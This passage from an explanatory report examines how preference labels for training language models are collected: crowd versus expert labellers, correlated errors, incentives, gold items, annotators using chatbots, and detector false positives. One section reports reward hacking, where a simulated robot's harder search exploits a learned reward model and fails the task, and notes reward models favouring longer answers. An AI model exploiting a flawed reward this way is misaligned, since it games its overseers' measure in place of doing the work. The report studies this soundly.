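Critics can also help decide which questions experts should check. *HLE-Verified* found that models' confidence in their answers was strongly associated with errors in the question or official answer. If several models confidently contradict the answer key, that question is a good candidate for a full expert check. This method won't find errors that the models share with the key, so experts should also check some questions chosen at random.

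A developer could measure what a critic adds by planting errors in half of a set of answers and randomly assigning experts to review them with or without the critic's comments. Some of the comments should be deliberately false. The experts' scores would show how many more real errors they find with the comments and how often confident but false comments lead them to abandon a correct judgment.

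## When can many cheap labels replace a few expert ones?

A developer can often buy many ordinary labels for the price of one expert label. The ordinary labels can be just as useful if annotators make different mistakes, because the mistakes largely cancel out. If most annotators make the same mistake, more labels only make the wrong answer look more certain. This trade-off is between expertise and pool size, and whether annotators are employed or anonymous affects it only indirectly, for example if everyone at one vendor picks up the same bad habit.

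### Nine annotators or one accountant

Suppose a developer has thousands of pairs of chatbot answers to income tax questions. One answer in each pair is correct, and the annotator has to pick it. An ordinary annotator is right 70% of the time and charges $10 a label, while an accountant is right 90% of the time and charges $100.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 what happens when people vote on a question like this. If each voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority, and a very large one is almost certain to. For nine annotators, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

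C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. The majority is right when k is five or more. Those five chances are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, which add up to about 90%. Nine ordinary labels cost $90, so the developer gets the accountant's accuracy for slightly less money. Larger purchases also favour the crowd a little. A vote among 25 ordinary annotators is right 98% of the time and costs $250, while a vote among three accountants is right 97% of the time and costs $300.

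Independence is hard to achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never communicate can still make correlated mistakes because they see the same evidence, share a language and habits of thought, or work under the same distractions. Annotators who work separately can make correlated mistakes too, since they read the same two answers and follow the same guidelines.

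### When the wrong answer sounds better

Now let the annotators share a taste for confident prose. In a fifth of the pairs, the wrong answer sounds more confident than the right one, and each annotator is right only 40% of the time. On the other pairs, each is right 77.5% of the time. The average is still 70%, so a developer who tested annotators one at a time would notice no difference. Voting produces very different results:

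| Annotators voting | Majority right if mistakes are independent | With the shared taste: misleading fifth | With the shared taste: other pairs | With the shared taste: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 87.1% | 76.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 26.7% | 96.8% | 82.8% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 21.3% | 99.1% | 83.5% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% | 99.9% | 83.0% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | Almost 100% | 80.4% |

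The nine annotators now reach only about 83% accuracy, and no crowd of any size matches the accountant. Adding a few more helps slightly, but beyond 15 the overall accuracy falls towards 80%, because a large crowd is nearly always right on the ordinary pairs and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which the voters' shared circumstances make each of them more likely to be wrong than right. In the tax example, that share is one fifth. If a shared influence lowers voters' accuracy but leaves it above 50%, the crowd can still reach the right answer, but it needs more voters.

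### How many votes is a crowd worth?

Statisticians often describe correlated votes by the number of independent votes that would vary as much by chance:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the correlation between two voters' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In the tax example, r is about 0.11, so the nine annotators are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. The effective number of independent annotators can't exceed 1/r, which is about 9.3, however many people the developer adds.

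*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula that estimates majority accuracy from the number of effective votes. For 4.8 votes it gives 83%, which is almost exactly right. For 9.3 votes it gives 91%, but the true accuracy of an unlimited crowd is 80%. The second estimate is wrong because r measures how much annotators' mistakes coincide, but not whether the majority ever favours the wrong answer.

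Suppose the members of a second crowd are right 85% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half. Their average accuracy and r are again 70% and 0.11. Nine of them reach 81%, slightly less than the first crowd. But they are more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, so 101 of them reach about 92%, and a larger group would do better still. A developer therefore needs to know what kinds of items the annotators get wrong, as well as how strongly their mistakes correlate.

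A panel's average score can also be more consistent than a single evaluator's but almost as biased. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 but whose random errors are independent. Averaging their scores cuts the random error to 0.29 of one person's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 people with independent biases would.

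Correlation among annotators could greatly reduce the value of a large workforce. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent annotators. Vendors do organise people into groups that share managers, guidelines and schedules, but the two researchers note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

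Better measurements exist for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The models averaged about 68% accuracy. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if their mistakes had been independent, but it was right only 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model. The nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

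Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, close to the tax example. The vote estimate is probably too high, because the answer key was the majority label of 100 people, so any mistake that most people share counted as correct.

### One label on each of many pairs

Having several people vote on each label makes sense when every label has to be reliable, as in a test. A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of pairs, so it can still learn a lot even if many of the labels are wrong.

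Suppose that when only one of two tax answers cites the relevant rule, that answer is correct 55% of the time. If annotators choose the wrong answer at random in 30% of pairs, they will choose the answer that cites the rule 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of the time. The accountant, with a 10% error rate, will choose it 54% of the time. The errors reduce the true five-point difference from an even split to two points in the ordinary labels and four in the accountant's.

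Random mistakes at rate e multiply the lean by 1 − 2e. The chance error in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many labels. A developer therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would with perfect labels, which is 6.25 times as many at a 30% error rate and 1.56 times as many at 10%. Four ordinary labels are thus as useful for detecting the lean as one from the accountant, and they cost $40 instead of $100.

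To learn as much as from 1,000 perfect labels, the developer would have these choices:

| Method | Pairs | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary label per pair | 6,250 | 6,250 | $62,500 |
| Majority of nine ordinary labels per pair | About 1,550 | About 14,000 | $140,000 |
| One accountant's label per pair | About 1,560 | About 1,560 | $156,000 |

Spreading ordinary labels over more pairs is much cheaper than collecting several votes on each pair, as long as extra pairs cost little to produce. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan and Lipton (2017) reached a similar conclusion about training image classifiers. They proved that, with a fixed budget and unlimited unlabelled examples, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if the workers are good enough. Their method can estimate each worker's reliability even when each example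 has only one label, by comparing the worker's labels with the predictions of the model being trained.

The rule is approximate and assumes that mistakes are random. On the misleading fifth of the tax pairs, the ordinary annotators' error rate is 60%, so 1 − 2e is −0.2. Most of their labels on these pairs favor the worse answer, and a larger dataset would teach the reward model that wrong preference more precisely.

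The same caution applies to labels from a model. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an LLM judge relabelled public preference data and matched the original human label 68% of the time. If the human labels were right and the judge's mistakes were random, about 7.6 of its labels would be worth one human label. Using the judge could still save money, since a model's labels cost so much less. But the errors in Kohli's panel were far from random, so a developer shouldn't assume that the judge's errors are random.

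### Weighting annotators by their skill

Dawid and Skene published the standard method for combining labels from annotators of unequal skill in 1979. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, usually the majority vote. It then compares each annotator's labels with that guess to estimate how often the annotator mistakes one answer for another, and improves the guess by giving more weight to annotators who appear more accurate. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

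When there are two possible answers and an annotator is right with probability p, the appropriate weight for their label is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. If one 90% annotator disagrees with two 65% annotators, the method therefore chooses the 90% annotator's answer. Labels from the same person have to be linked, but an account number is enough for that, so the method also works with anonymous crowds.

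The method assumes that annotators make independent mistakes once the correct answer is fixed. When they share a mistake, it treats their agreement as a sign of skill. On the tax pairs with the shared taste, the accountant and an ordinary annotator would each match the majority of the nine ordinary annotators about 76% of the time, though the ordinary annotator's own vote would raise their rate slightly. The accountant would therefore seem no better than anyone else at the first step. On the misleading pairs, the accountant would match the majority only 31% of the time, mostly because the accountant would be right when the majority was wrong.

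Kohli found that the method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on the panel of nine models (70.7% against 72.0%). Weighting each model by its measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the result only to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists extensions of the method that allow for difficult items, similar workers, or a bias that depends on the task. *JABER* (2026) works more directly, tracking two possible explanations for agreement as new judgments of a label arrive, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias. This should keep a developer from becoming too confident too soon. But no calculation on the labels alone can reveal a mistake that every annotator makes.

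A small amount of outside information can reveal a pattern in the crowd's errors. If the accountant checked 100 randomly chosen tax pairs, for $10,000, they would disagree with the crowd's majority on about 24. About 14 of those disagreements would be among the 20 misleading pairs, and only ten among the other 80. Someone who read the 24 pairs could well notice that the crowd kept choosing the more confident answer.

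### How training enlarges a shared taste

A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the trained model, because training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose annotators compare two equally correct tax answers, one confident and one cautious, and choose the confident one 53% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this preference exactly will score the confident answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

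Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show what happens next in an ideal version of RLHF. Training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δr/λ), where Δr is the difference in reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model will give the confident one this often:

| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers after training |
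|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

A three-point lean among annotators can therefore become a lean of more than 40 points in the model. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because they favour neither kind of answer. These figures assume training reaches its mathematical optimum, which real training may not. The two researchers developed the argument for a different shared error, a shift in annotators' judgment under emotional strain, which they haven't yet shown to occur. But the calculation applies to any taste annotators share.

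Researchers have measured a bias toward longer answers in reward models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia trained a reward model on English-language labels from generalists, software engineers and people with science degrees. When a correct and an incorrect answer were both concise, the model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect answer was longer, this fell to 59.8%, even though specialists had supplied more than 40% of the labels. A reward model trained on labels for other languages dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%, but its prompts, vendor and annotators were all different, so the reason isn't clear.

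Accurate labels don't fully protect against this kind of failure either. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer from human comparisons of its attempts. The labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the annotator picked a winner. With 300 labels, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs when it searched gently for actions with high predicted rewards. When it searched harder, it failed in all 20, pulling about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The scorer was accurate on the kinds of attempts that people had compared, but the harder search found others that it scored too highly. More accurate labels on the original attempts couldn't have fixed this, so the developer would have to collect new labels on the behaviour that training produces.

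### Do expert labels train better models?

Nobody seems to have published a clean comparison of expert and crowd labels. To run one, researchers would collect labels from both groups on the same pairs of answers, train one model on each set of labels, and compare the results against a standard that came from neither group. They should then repeat the test with equal budgets instead of equal numbers of labels, since developers usually have to choose between a few expert labels and many cheap ones.

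MultiPref has expert and crowd labels for the same pairs, so it could support at least the first round, but Jha did not train reward models on it. Suitable data is scarce, partly because developers discard information that such a test would need. For example, Nvidia released its earlier HelpSteer2 dataset without annotators' identities.

HelpSteer3 comes closest, because Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on labels from different groups. Scale AI recruited the generalists, people with science and engineering degrees, and working software engineers. The groups judged different prompts, however, and produced different numbers of labels. The scores below are the percentage of pairs on which the reward model preferred the better answer in two public tests:

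| Labels used for training | Number of labelled pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and engineering specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| All three groups | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The science specialists' labels did about as well as the generalists' with roughly a quarter as many pairs. This is consistent with one expert label being worth several ordinary ones, but the science prompts may have prepared the model better for the tests. Doubling the number of ordinary labels may also add little once a model has thousands. The combined dataset did best, but it was also the largest and most varied.

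Expertise didn't guarantee better results even in the experts' own field. The model trained on the software engineers' labels scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's coding questions, while the model trained on the science specialists' labels scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instructions were responsible, because the engineers were asked to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the test rewarded only correctness.

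The researchers then used their reward models to train a chatbot. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on all three English-language groups. It reached 80.7 with an older reward model and 69.8 with the one trained on other languages, even though that model had scored highest on RM-Bench. So a reward model's test score is a weak guide to how well the resulting chatbot will perform. Arena Hard also relies on an LLM judge, which may share the reward model's bias toward long answers. The experiment shows that labels from a carefully managed pool with many specialists can train a strong model, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from their expertise.

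### Sending only the hard pairs to an expert

A developer can combine the two groups by sending only some items to experts. In the tax example, it could ask three ordinary annotators about each pair and pay the accountant only when they disagree. The accountant would judge 56% of the pairs, and the final labels would be right 89% of the time at an average cost of $86 a pair. That is almost as accurate as having the accountant judge every pair, and it costs $14 less per pair. It is also more accurate than using nine ordinary votes, which are right 83% of the time and cost $90 a pair.

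This works because the misleading pairs often divide the annotators. If the wrong answers were persuasive enough to fool nine annotators in ten, all three would choose wrongly on 73% of the misleading pairs, and the accountant would never see those. A developer should therefore send the accountant some unanimous pairs too. The accountant might also be less accurate on the pairs they receive, since some of these will be hard for anyone.

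Most research on routing is about whether to send a pair to a language model or a person, rather than to a crowd or experts. Miranda and colleagues collected MultiPref as part of a project on learning which pairs need human feedback. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels everything first. A reward model trained on those labels then helps identify the pairs that the language model probably got wrong, and people relabel only those. *RLTHF* reports that this can match the quality of fully human labelling with much less human work. It also notes that a company's own subject specialists may be the only people allowed to see its data, so saving their time is especially valuable.

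Language models can sometimes label difficult items more reliably than people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of reward models, found this to be true of mathematics and code, because its human annotators weren't experts in every kind of problem. Labels from language models working under human guidance agreed best with a human-verified set. The project's staff had helped create that set, so the result may partly reflect a shared view of what counts as a good answer.

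A larger test suggests that routing is difficult in practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people recruited through Prolific on 3,957 items. These included questions such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so always choosing the right source when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

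The researchers tried to approach that figure by using the model's and annotators' confidence to decide whose answer to accept. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and annotator group, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the model or the annotators alone, whichever was better. Confidence was too weak a guide, since Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one only 73% of the time. The method fails most easily on items where the model is confidently wrong, because those never reach a person.

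Showing people the model's suggestions first did not solve the problem. The groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when they worked without suggestions, but on 20.6% when they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. They did better with suggestions on the items that Sonnet got right. The researchers did not treat this as a controlled experiment, but people probably adopted some of the model's mistakes and so shared errors that would otherwise have been independent.

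## How do pay, checking and AI use affect the work?

Annotators who can judge an answer correctly don't always take the trouble. Suppose a vendor pays $2 for each comparison of two long answers. An annotator who reads both and looks up a doubtful claim needs eight minutes per comparison and earns $15 an hour. Another, who skims them and picks the one that sounds more confident, needs one minute and earns $120 an hour. Both submit a single click, which doesn't show how carefully they read.

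Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this problem as an annotator who judges some share of the items carefully and guesses at random on the rest. This carelessness is hard to detect because careful annotators also disagree. If two careful annotators agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate for InstructGPT, someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will still agree with a careful colleague on about 68%. In a sample of 100 pairs, chance alone often moves the figure by four or five points, so a company could easily confuse a careless annotator with a careful one.

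For three of four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues estimated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels to assess one annotator. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, checking that many every week would take so much expert time that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

### What each safeguard misses

Developers and vendors combine several safeguards, because each has gaps:

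| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test | Keeps out people who lack the skill | Effort that falls after hiring, or candidates who had help |
| Gold items | Expose guessing and known mistakes | Carelessness on other items, and errors in the answer key |
| Several people label the same item | Exposes annotators who often differ from the rest | Shared errors, and the difference between a mistake and a minority view |
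| One person labels the same item twice | Exposes random guessing | Consistent shortcuts |
| Peer review | Finds faults that another annotator notices | Faults the reviewer shares, and reviewers who rush |
| Batch sampling | Stops batches with many errors | Scattered errors, and errors the checkers share |
| Time tracking | Exposes implausibly fast work | Slow work by someone who isn't paying attention |
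| Hourly pay or salary | Removes the reward for rushing | Idle time and careless work, unless someone also checks quality |

Liu and colleagues favour giving annotators some items twice, since this requires neither an expert nor a correct answer. In their model, the chance that the two labels match is

1/2 + e(1 − d)/2

where e is the share of items the annotator judges carefully, and d is the chance that even a careful annotator effectively guesses on the second viewing. If d is 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items matches 86% of the time. That gap is almost twice as large as the one between 73% and 68%.

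Checking whether annotators repeat their own answers works less well when careful people often change their minds, like the pathologists who repeated a borderline diagnosis only about half the time. It also fails if a lazy annotator follows a rule instead of answering at random, because someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent.

### Safe RLHF's 90% rule

The Safe RLHF project screened its annotators and checked their work in batches. The vendor's quality team reviewed each finished batch, and Dai and colleagues then checked at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection. The researchers considered full agreement unrealistic and too expensive, and thought that demanding it might impose their own biases on the data.

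Suppose a batch contains 500 labels and the researchers check 50. They accept it if they disagree with five or fewer. The chance of acceptance depends on how much of the whole batch they would agree with:

| Labels in the batch the researchers would agree with | Chance that they accept the batch |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 80% | 4% |

The rule stops nearly all batches with twice the permitted level of disagreement, but it is unreliable near the threshold. A batch that exactly meets the standard fails almost two times in five. Larger batches make the test more reliable. If the researchers checked 500 labels out of 5,000, a batch at 85% would almost never pass, but the annotator would have produced thousands of labels before anyone noticed the problem.

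A 90% threshold is hard to reach when answers are closely matched. Liu and colleagues estimated that most pairs in one Peking University preference dataset were near an even split. If Safe RLHF's pairs were similar, annotators could have passed by learning the researchers' tastes, or because the researchers saw each label first and accepted any reasonable choice. In describing the rule, Dai and colleagues don't say whether the researchers judged the pairs before seeing the labels.

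### When bonuses work

Companies can also pay for quality directly. The best-known experiments are more than a decade old and tested simple tasks, not preference labels. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to different payment schemes for proofreading an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. The basic pay was $0.50. When workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that others had found, they found 1.3 more on average. Giving everyone the extra dollar had the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker instead of about $0.97.

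Some workers also learned that they would receive the basic pay if they found just one mistake. With no bonus on offer, they found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without this guarantee. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers without the guarantee tried harder because they feared having their work rejected. Secure pay might therefore reduce effort if nobody checks the work. But a task lasting a few minutes is a poor model of a salaried job, because an employee who does bad work can lose future income.

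The effect of a bonus depended on its size and on the task. A $0.05 bonus made little difference. A $1 bonus helped people spot differences between pictures, but had no detectable effect on how well they transcribed accented speech and at most a small effect on how well they read handwriting. People who spent longer on proofreading and picture comparison tended to do better, while those who spent longer on transcribing speech or reading handwriting did not. Bonuses therefore seem to work mainly when extra effort improves the result.

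Before offering bonuses, a developer could pay a fixed rate for a small batch and check whether annotators who take longer are more accurate. On a tax question, five more minutes might be enough to discover that a cited rule doesn't exist. But a generalist won't learn to find a subtle error in a mathematical proof in that time, so for proofs the developer needs expertise more than incentives.

### Gold items that look ordinary

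A developer who pays bonuses for accurate preference labels needs a way to measure accuracy. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items, the questions used to check annotators, should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. If people are evenly split on which of two responses is better, an annotator's choice doesn't show whether they read them. If a gold item looks unusual, annotators can recognize it and be careful only with that item.

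They chose gold items from pairs on which an existing reward model was very confident. On most of six datasets, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They suggest having experts then remove doubtful items. An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared these items with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who got every gold item right were more accurate on the remaining work than those who missed one, and this gap was larger for the ordinary-looking items than for the obvious checks. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking items are better at identifying careful annotators, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes careless ones improve.

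The method selects easy items because it relies on reward models' confidence. Annotators could pass all of them and still miss the well-written falsehoods that matter most. They could also pass by asking a chatbot. The developer should add some difficult items with answers that experts have checked independently.

Adding gold items solves the incentive problem more slowly than one might expect. Suppose annotators receive a bonus for scoring at least 90%. A careful annotator might miss the bonus on a short test through bad luck, and so has reason to aim well above 90%. Luck matters less on a long test, so the annotator can safely cut effort until accuracy is just above 90%.

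Liu and colleagues proved that this behaviour slows the gains from longer tests. With n gold items and a single bonus, the gap between the company's result and the one it could get by seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that if pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 items to 400 would cut the gap to about 44% of its former size with a single bonus, and to 25% with steadily rising pay. These rates describe large tests and annotators who respond precisely to incentives, so a vendor can't use them to decide which scheme is better with 20 gold items.

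### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Since 2022, annotators have been able to save effort by letting a language model do the task. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers' two estimates of the share of summaries that came from a language model were 33% and 46%. But they had only 46 summaries from 44 people, and the uncertainty around the estimates ran from 20% to 61%.

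A larger study the next month found a similar rate on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI for the same kind of summary. They then tested whether different instructions and obstacles would reduce AI use among 720 people. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image, so that they could not copy it, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

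Self-reports of AI use are harder to interpret, because people may not admit to it. In the same experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers flagged by the strictest tests said they had used ChatGPT. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a later survey of about 800 Prolific users. About two-thirds said they had never used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did very often. Many who used it said they did so when instructions were unclear, so clearer instructions might reduce AI use as well as mistakes.

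The platform can make a large difference to how much participants use AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they couldn't confirm it with certainty. Participants on both platforms were in the United States, had approval ratings above 98%, and were strangers to the researchers, so anonymity alone can't explain the difference.

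*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds. Forty-four of those 100 had seen AI use in their data. The true share could be higher or lower, because others may have missed it, but researchers worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to complete the survey.

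These studies all cover written text and don't measure how many annotators ask AI to choose between two answers. That would be harder to detect, since a click has no writing style. It could also make the combined labels less accurate, even if each individual label is as accurate as before. In the earlier tax example, nine independent annotators who were each right 70% of the time reached 90% accuracy by majority vote. If three of them instead submit the same answer from a chatbot that is also right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 82%, because their votes are no longer independent.

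AI can help with the immediate task. In the 2023 Prolific study, AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40% against 31%), though they were also more alike. When researchers asked workers not to use AI, even the summaries that appeared to be human-written kept fewer keywords. A developer that wants good summaries might reasonably allow AI, but one that wants independent human judgments should not, and both need to know whether workers used it.

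### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Contractors known to their employers use AI too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on September 22, 2026, describes three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost this work for using AI. One admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which supplies specialists. Mercor said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

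An internal document told the contractors who review other people's work not to use AI detectors because "they are not reliable". Reviewers instead look for several signs together, including repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The document also told them not to explain their suspicions to the worker, because this would make AI use easier to hide.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, reported trying to sabotage training by sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes picking the worst one. Random labels add no information about which answer is better, but reversed labels do more harm because each one cancels out a correct label. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating prompts. That is probably right if only a few people do it independently, but a coordinated group could teach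 a reward model the wrong preference.

Gold items would quickly expose someone who always picks the worst answer. They work less well against someone who does so occasionally, or who recognises the gold items and answers them correctly. These accounts show that both kinds of misconduct happen even when workers have a contract and a known identity, but they come from too few sources, all anonymous, to show how often.

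### What a false accusation costs

Detectors work poorly on short answers and on text a person has edited. In the Mechanical Turk study, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged only six of ten summaries the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. Veselovsky and colleagues did much better with a classifier trained on summaries of the same abstracts, but a vendor would have to train a similar classifier for each kind of task.

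A detector that rarely flags honest work can still flag many honest people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators use AI. A detector that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 60 people correctly and 45 wrongly, so more than two in five of those flagged would be honest. Repeated checks increase the risk to each honest annotator. If each honest submission independently has a 5% chance of being flagged, an honest annotator who submits 20 has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

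Records of typing and pasting are better evidence of AI use than writing style. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a relatively reliable sign of it in surveys. But someone can paste their own notes, or retype a chatbot's answer. Blocking pasting removes this evidence, and on Mechanical Turk it also lowered the quality of responses.

An annotator whose work is wrongly rejected may lose pay or future work. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating. Three rejections would take a worker with 100 approved tasks below the 98% that Xu and Malkin required. The developer also loses good labels and perhaps an experienced annotator. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, often relying on signs such as an AI-like style or fast completion. Secret criteria make mistakes harder to correct, because an annotator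 can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

A developer can often deal with suspect labels without accusing anyone. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend analysing data both with and without suspected AI responses. A developer could similarly train two reward models, one with the suspect labels and one without, and investigate individual labellers only if the results differ enough to matter.

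### Could distress bias the labels?

Working conditions might also change what annotators prefer. In a paper dated September 30, 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained stress may favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional agreement. In the earlier example of the user whose friend forgot their birthday, a distressed annotator might prefer the reply that agrees the friend is selfish, but after a week's rest might prefer the one that asks about other explanations.

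Strain might change the preference labels that annotators give, but this hypothesis is untested. The evidence for severe strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Annotators might carry that strain into preference work if they switch between tasks, or experience it while comparing replies about abuse or self-harm.

If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, that reply's share of all labels rises by three points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift, and training can greatly enlarge it, as the previous section showed.

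A company could test the hypothesis with records it may already have, by checking whether an annotator's preference for validating replies increases with exposure to distressing material. The hypothesis would look weaker if preferences stayed stable after the company accounted for changes in topics, models and guidelines. Outsiders can only examine finished models, and unusual warmth toward distressed users might be a deliberate product choice. If the effect is real, a salary alone wouldn't remove it, because employees can read the same material all day. Shorter shifts and rotation between tasks might help more.

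### What would salaries improve?

A salary removes the direct reward for rushing and could make learning complicated guidelines worthwhile for annotators. But it doesn't show how much effort they put in, and the proofreading experiment suggests that companies still need to check the work. The threat of losing a good job may, however, be a stronger incentive than that of losing $0.50.

Repeat work has a clearer advantage because evidence about each annotator accumulates. If an expert checks 20 of an annotator's labels each week, the company has 300 checked labels after 15 weeks, which is within the range that Liu, Wang and colleagues considered necessary. Someone who labels 20 items and leaves doesn't provide enough evidence. The company can also correct regular annotators and see whether they improve. Annotators can be unsalaried and anonymous, as long as each person keeps the same account.

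When employers know who their annotators are, they can more easily stop dismissed workers from returning under new accounts and confirm that the person who passed the screening test is doing the work. One researcher in the 2026 survey preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks for this kind of control. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't measure label quality.

No published experiment appears to have measured how any of these three changes affects preference labels. A vendor could test this by recruiting one pool of equally skilled people and randomly offering them pay per label, hourly pay or a six-month salary, with the same guidelines and checks. Within each group, it could assign half to work under their own names and half under lasting pseudonyms. The vendor could use planted errors to measure accuracy, and should also compare the cost of each correct label,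 since salaried annotators might be more careful but much slower.

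## What are the risks and benefits of feedback from anonymous users and voters?

AI companies also get feedback from people they have never hired or paid. Users rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down, and visitors to public websites vote on which of two answers is better. They ask their own questions and follow no guidelines, so their feedback is good evidence of what people like when they use AI for their own purposes, but not of whether the answers are correct.

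### From thumbs to rewards

Unlike a preference label, which compares two answers, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. A developer can train a reward model to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up, then combine that prediction with other rewards, such as a score for correctness.

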